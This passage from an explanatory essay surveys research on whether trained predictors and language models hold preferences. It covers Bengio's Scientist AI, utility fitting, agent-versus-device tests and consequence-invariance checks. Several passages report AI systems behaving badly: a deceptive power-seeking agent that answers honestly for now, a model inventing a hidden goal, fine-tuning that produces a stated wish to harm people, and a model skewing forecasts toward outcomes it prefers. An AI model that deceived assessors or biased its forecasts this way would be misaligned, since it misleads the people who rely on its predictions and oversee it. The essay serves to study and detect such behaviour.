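People could also use the Predictor's answers to build agents. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and receiving a plan that includes building an agent to do it. The guardrail might block the plan, but only if its designers count building such an agent as harmful and the Predictor detects the risk.

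### Learning how to think without reward

Byrnes doubts that a system trained without reward could be competent enough for difficult work. He once favoured such predictors but became less enthusiastic, partly because he thinks reward is central to human thought. In his view, ideas in the brain gain influence both by predicting correctly and by leading to reward. Without reward, the brain couldn't choose between *self-fulfilling hypotheses*, which come true because the brain adopts them.

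"I will move my arm" is a self-fulfilling hypothesis if it causes the arm to move, and "I will start this problem by drawing a diagram" can be self-fulfilling in the same way. Suppose a forecaster is trying to work out whether the store will run out, and it can begin by counting sacks or by humming a tune. It does whichever it predicts it will do, so either prediction would be perfectly accurate. Prediction error alone therefore gives it no reason to prefer counting. Byrnes thinks a system needs to learn such preferences to break hard problems into parts, brainstorm and give up on dead ends.

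The Scientist AI design has a partial answer. The Explainer learns which hidden statements help explain the data, and Bengio and colleagues say that any learned component that chooses tools should count a choice as successful if it improves the Predictor's fit. Counting sacks would then score higher than humming because it leads to better forecasts. This amounts to a reward for useful thoughts, so the Explainer needs a way to evaluate them. But the evaluator doesn't have to rank a full store above an empty one, so it needn't give the Predictor an ordering over outcomes in the world.

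It is less clear whether this reward is enough for research that takes months and has no known answer in the data. A system might need to try an approach, notice that it is failing and learn from the result. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold run searches, use tools and pass the results to the Predictor as information, but they forbid training the Predictor on the downstream effects of those actions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that developers who let their systems explore freely will stay ahead. Bengio and colleagues argue that their Predictor could in principle retain a language model's ability to predict text, but even then it might not conduct research as well as a system trained by trial and error. Byrnes himself allows that a system might manage without reward.

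### Evidence by December 2026

The paper contains no experiments. As of December 2026, there seem to be no published tests of a trained Scientist AI Predictor and no formal independent critiques of the 2026 paper. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is independent but informal, and Lu and Bengio's favourable account is not independent. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

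Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the safety argument by training many small Predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for networks that underestimate harm in a coordinated way. Finding many would refute the claim that such networks are rare, while finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the search might have missed them.

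## Testing whether a trained predictor has preferences

Nobody can test a trained Scientist AI yet, but language models can be tested, and they also begin as predictors. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing, which produces a *base model*. Further training turns it into an assistant, which may tell a user that it would rather write a poem than a spam email. Anyone who wants forecasts from such a system needs to know whether it ranks the outcomes it forecasts.

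### Rival descriptions of a language model

Good predictions don't show what kind of system produced them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine things that a trained language model might be. Some, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb or a predictive model of the world, have no ordering over outcomes. Others have one, such as an agent that pursues long-run predictive accuracy or a deceptive agent that seeks power.

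A pure predictor and an agent that wants long-run accuracy can behave differently. The predictor gives the best forecast for each word separately. The agent might choose early words that make later ones easy to predict, for example by steering a story into a repeated phrase. It would then be making its own predictions accurate, like a forecaster whose prediction of a bank run causes the run.

Hubinger and colleagues think current language models are plausibly predictive models of the world. They compare the training text to the output of a camera pointed at the world. To predict that text, the model has to represent the people and events behind it, including what those people want. On this view, when the model outputs "I want the job", it is predicting that someone in that situation would write those words.

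On the *simulator* view, any goals in the text belong to the characters the model is predicting. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a post he secretly wants. In the continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent David's ambition, but it need not have any ambition itself.

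On this view, the assistant is also a character, so its statements about itself are weak evidence of the predictor's preferences. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with text about hiding a secret goal, the model generated a continuation in which the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about dangerous AI, so the model probably filled in the goal that such a character would have.

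### What reinforcement learning changes

Pretraining compares a model's predictions with existing text. Reinforcement learning scores whole answers, or results such as a working program, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Somebody's ordering over outcomes has then shaped the network, and that ordering could now be represented in several places.

Training may have changed only the character the model portrays. For example, training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code unasked suggests a malicious character, while writing it on request suggests an obliging one.

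The ordering could also lie in how the network chooses between characters. Suppose developers reward an assistant for keeping users engaged. The network might learn to switch to whichever character holds each user's attention, even if none of the characters cares about attention. An assessor who studied each character separately would miss this ordering.

The network could instead acquire a goal that belongs to no character. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any human text, as it has in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues think that further training of a language model is more likely to reuse characters the model already has. One reason is that this training may mostly draw out abilities the model learned from text, though this may become less true as developers expand it. Another is that reusing characters is an easy way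 to fit the training signal, and they are less sure whether that will change. They had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

One way to look for preferences is to offer a model many pairs of outcomes and see whether a single ranking explains its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

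There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so they compared only the most informative ones. To these choices they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome an average utility $m$ and a spread $s$. For two outcomes numbered 1 and 2, the probability of choosing the first is

$$\Phi(d/w),\qquad d=m_1-m_2,\qquad w^2=s_1^2+s_2^2.$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the averages, $w$ combines the two spreads, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half.

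The fit improved as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often choices among three outcomes form a cycle, like the forager's with berries, fish and nuts. The largest models' choices did so less than 1 per cent of the time, far less often than random choices would. A model that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight equally likely patterns of choices are cycles.

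A model can have a low rate of cycles because of a habit unrelated to outcomes. Suppose it always picks the first option, and the researcher always lists foods alphabetically. It will choose berries over fish, fish over nuts and berries over nuts, which is a perfect ordering. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always picks the first option then chooses each food over any other half the time, and the rate of cycles returns to a quarter.

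Even a real ranking may not be a preference. If a model has learned the populations of cities, its answers to "which city is larger?" will form few cycles, but that doesn't show that it wants cities to be large. Similarly, a model could answer the question about preferred outcomes by predicting what people usually say.

The ranking might also belong to a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues used the same kind of questions to simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and political groups with a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. One network can therefore produce many utility functions, and its default one may be the assistant character's. An assessor could ask several characters the same questions and see which parts of the ranking stay the same.

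Mazeika and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the rankings reflect more than the choices used to fit them. Simple statistical readouts of a network's internal activity could predict the fitted utilities, more accurately in larger models. And when models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The readouts show that the network contains information about the utilities. The utilities also predict another kind of stated choice, but this does not show that the model works towards those outcomes.

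### Disputes over a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that one ranking is enough to predict a model's preferences. They gave seven open-weight models pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. They presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, with random labels for the options.

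Chawla and colleagues use a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model chooses fish over nuts 60 per cent of the time and nuts over berries 70 per cent of the time, it should choose fish over berries at least 70 per cent of the time. Choices have this property whenever they come from a single ranking with the same kind of random noise on every item. The models violated it by more than chance would explain in nearly all cases, and the violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

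This result doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. Suppose fish has an average utility of 2 and a spread of 3, while nuts and berries have averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5. The formula gives fish over nuts 63 per cent of the time, nuts over berries 92 per cent, and fish over berries only 74 per cent. These choices fail the stricter test even though the averages form a single ranking.

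A cycle of majority choices is harder to explain away, and Chawla and colleagues found one in GPT-OSS 20B. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the model usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single set of averages can produce this cycle, however noisy the choices are.

Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model draws on several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses each of these rankings a third of the time: fish, nuts, berries; nuts, berries, fish; and berries, fish, nuts. Every draw is consistent, but overall the model chooses fish over nuts two thirds of the time, and does the same for nuts over berries and berries over fish. This fits the simulator view, with each draw coming from a different character, although they make no claim about what happens inside the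 network.

One ranking was enough to explain Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers required nearly five. But OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations also required nearly five, even though populations have only one correct order. Needing several rankings can therefore reflect confused knowledge as well as conflicting values. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, so the study doesn't settle whether much larger ones follow a single ranking.

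A model's numerical answers can also be inconsistent. If a model judges that somebody would pay 8 coins for a basket of fish and 5 for a bag of nuts, it should also judge that the person would pay 3 to swap the nuts for the fish. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested relations like this one and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The judgements were about a person's preferences, so the result shows that it is hard to get a utility function from a model's numbers, but not that the model has no preferences of its own.

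A model's stated preferences may also differ from its choices. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this preference if asked directly. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes how to look for these gaps by comparing the principles a model states with its choices in specific cases, then changing details such as an option's wording. If a small change of wording reverses the choice, the assessor has measured a response to the wording and should not treat it as a ranking of outcomes.

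### Whether the ranking affects anything else

A person who strongly prefers one charity to another might work harder for the first. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for this effect in seven language models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about policies and about saving lives across different countries, religions and animal species. These utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices held back from the fit.

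Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

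| What differed between the two requests | How often judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The uncertainty range around 51.2 per cent was 48.7 to 53.6, which includes the 50 per cent expected by chance. The plea for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. A ranking can therefore predict choices almost perfectly without detectably affecting how well a model works.

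The harmful outcomes did make the writing worse, so stated consequences sometimes matter. But Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to a familiar kind of request. The experiment also measured only writing quality, and a model might still act on its ranking when it chooses which file to delete or which supplier to pay.

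### Comparing an agent with a device

An assessor can ask whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than a habit does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this question into a calculation. It defines a *device* as a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if you face a wall, turn right", and an *agent* as a system described by its goal and its model of its surroundings.

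For each kind of description, they average the probability of the observed behaviour over all the candidates. If $M_g$ is the average for agents and $M_d$ the average for devices, and both were equally likely at the start, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

The test uses a small grid containing four coloured balloons and an object that moves one square at a time. Each of the four candidate goals is to reach a different balloon. The agents make mistakes at an unknown rate, so the calculation averages over every rate from 0 to 1. The candidate devices choose each move based on the previous move and whatever lies directly ahead.

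Suppose the object takes ten steps to the right across empty squares, straight towards the red balloon, and the other balloons lie behind it. The red goal gives this path a probability of 1/11. Sharing the weight among four goals brings $M_g$ to about 0.023. The devices have to learn from scratch the habit of continuing to the right, which gives an $M_d$ of 0.0035. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore 0.87.

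If the object follows the walls once around a six-by-six-square room, only half of its 20 moves are good ones for reaching any given balloon. A device that turns at walls explains this path far better than an agent seeking a balloon does, and the probability that the object is a device is above 0.99.

The answer depends on the lists of candidates. If "walk around the room" were one of the goals, the object might look like an agent again. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. The calculation also doesn't show whether the system plans. Orseau and colleagues point out that the part of AlphaGo that picks moves by reacting to the board, without searching ahead, is still easiest to describe as trying to win at Go.

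For a language model, the list of devices should include "a predictor of human writing", because that short description already explains much of the model's output, including its statements about wanting things. An assessor who compared goals only with simple reflexes would classify too many models as agents.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require a list of specific goals. They generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward function and finding a policy that does well on it. They train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier gives a new policy a 0.8 probability of belonging to the second group, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

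In artificial worlds with ten states, Xu and Rivera found that the most useful sign of a policy made for a reward was that it stayed in the same state less often. Such policies also kept more states within reach. They also trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on either every word fragment in a text or only a few. A classifier could partly tell these versions apart by their internal activity, including on a second dataset. But the training loss ranks only forecasts in both cases, so the experiment detected how much feedback a model had received, not whether it had a goal. Xu and Rivera describe the results as preliminary.

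### Changing what an answer would cause

The most direct test of a predictor is to keep the evidence the same, change the consequences its answer would have, and check whether the answer changes. If consequence-invariant training has worked, the answer should stay the same.

The test should ask about an event that the answer can't affect, because otherwise a different answer might be correct. Suppose an assessor gives the system a village's harvest records and asks for the probability that the village ran out of grain last winter. In one version, a high answer sends grain to hungry families, and in another it takes grain away from them. A third version mentions no consequence.

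| Possible result | No consequence | High answer feeds families | High answer takes their grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers stay the same | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Any mention of stakes raises the answer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Answers favour the families | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Only the last row looks like a preference. In the middle row, mentioning the stakes changes the forecast, but the answer doesn't depend on who gains. The extra text can also be evidence about the outcome. A relief fund might exist because many stores ran out, in which case a good forecaster should raise its estimate. Reversing the consequence while keeping the fund in both versions helps to rule this out.

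There is evidence that stakes affect models' forecasts. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the beliefs that models state with and without payoffs attached to the decision. When the models answered directly, adding payoffs shifted their stated beliefs well beyond sampling noise, by 0.16 to 0.24 on the paper's measure of distortion. Fine-tuning the models to answer directly reduced this to between 0.02 and 0.12. These figures suggest that payoffs distort stated beliefs, but they don't show a preference because they don't measure whether the beliefs moved towards outcomes the models favoured.

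Marks and colleagues report a result that looks more like a preference. They wrote a message in which a person tosses a coin to decide what Claude Sonnet 4.5 will do next. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, one of the model's most preferred tasks, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water, one of its least preferred. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

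The test covered 50 combinations of tasks and sides of the coin. Of the probability it put on heads and tails, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave much more than half to the side assigned to the preferred task. Its base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent, the right forecast for a fair coin. This comparison shows that the bias came from the later training.

The simplest version of the simulator view does not easily explain this result, because the model was continuing the person's message rather than the assistant's reply. One explanation is that the assistant's preferences influenced the model's forecast of someone else's coin flip. Another is that later training taught the network to expect harmless conversations, in which case "heads" would be a forecasting error rather than a preference. An assessor could try to distinguish between these explanations by asking the model to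 predict a coin flip that decides between two harmless tasks, one of which it tends to choose over the other.

Either way, the result matters for forecasting, because a model that overestimates the chance of harmless outcomes when predicting a coin flip might also underestimate the chance that a tiger is nearby.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from beliefs

A choice depends on both what a system wants and what it believes. Levine notes that an observer who sees only choices can't work out both, even in principle, without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and world model lead to the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann make a similar argument about inferring what people want from what they do.

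In the forager example, the river still offers a 0.6 chance of food and a 0.01 chance of a tiger, and the field still offers a 0.9 chance of food. An experimenter varies the chance of a tiger in the field and records which route the forager takes.

Two foragers both value food at 10. One has accurate beliefs and values a tiger at −100. The other values a tiger at only −20 but is anxious, and believes the difference in danger between the field and the safer river is five times what it really is.

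| True chance of a tiger in the field | Chance the anxious forager believes | Field's score minus river's, accurate forager | Field's score minus river's, anxious forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | −16 | −16 |

The two foragers switch routes at the same point and by the same margin. Further trials of this kind won't distinguish them, because one forager's larger error in belief exactly cancels its smaller dislike of tigers. A third forager that wants to meet tigers could also take the same routes, if it had accurate beliefs and always picked the option it scored lowest.

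An observer who already knows the forager's goal can use the same experiment to infer its beliefs. If the forager is known to value a tiger at −100, it must believe the chance of a tiger is 0.04 when it switches. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that generalises this method. If an agent's utility is known, and it responds nearly optimally to many changes in its surroundings, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the things that affect its utility.

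An assessor can also ask a model for its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then find the utilities that would best explain the decision. The anxious forager would be identifiable because it would state a probability of 0.16 when the true chance was 0.04.

This works only if the system acts on the beliefs it states. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* reports that before fine-tuning, when its models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions differed from the action their stated beliefs implied. Costs fitted to those decisions could reflect mistakes in applying the payoffs rather than the models' values.

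The same difficulty affects the list by Hubinger and colleagues. An honest predictor and a deceptive agent that finds accuracy useful for now could give identical answers to every question in a test. To tell them apart, an assessor needs information beyond the answers, such as knowledge of how training selected the network or evidence about its internal workings.

### What an assessor can say

The tests support narrower claims than "this model has preferences", but some of those claims are enough to act on. If a model's forecast changes according to the effects the forecast would have, an assessor has good reason not to rely on it, whether the cause is a goal, a character the model is imitating, or a faulty pattern learned in training.

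| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than a quarter of sampled triples form cycles, across orders and wordings | One ranking summarises the model's answers to these questions well | Whether the ranking is a preference, whose it is, and whether it affects anything else the model does |
| Majority choices form cycles that repeated sampling confirms | No single ranking explains these choices | Whether the model has several rankings, confused knowledge or no preferences |
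| High-ranked outcomes don't improve the model's work | The fitted ranking isn't a detectable incentive for this work | Whether it affects other decisions |
| A goal explains behaviour better than the listed devices | Describing the system by that goal helps to predict it | Whether the goal is represented inside, and whether a device missing from the list would do better |
| A device explains behaviour better than the listed goals | Those goals add little to predictions in the situations tested | Whether the system has a goal that nobody listed |
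| Answers move in opposite directions when the consequences are reversed | The forecasts are unsafe to use where similar consequences are at stake | Whether the cause is the network's own goal, a character's goal or a learned expectation |
| Answers stay the same when the consequences change | Any effect of these consequences is too small for the test to detect | Whether other stakes would move the answers, or the system behaves differently outside a test |
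| The base model passes and the further-trained model fails | Later training introduced the bias, so the base model may be the better source of forecasts | Which part of the later training caused it |
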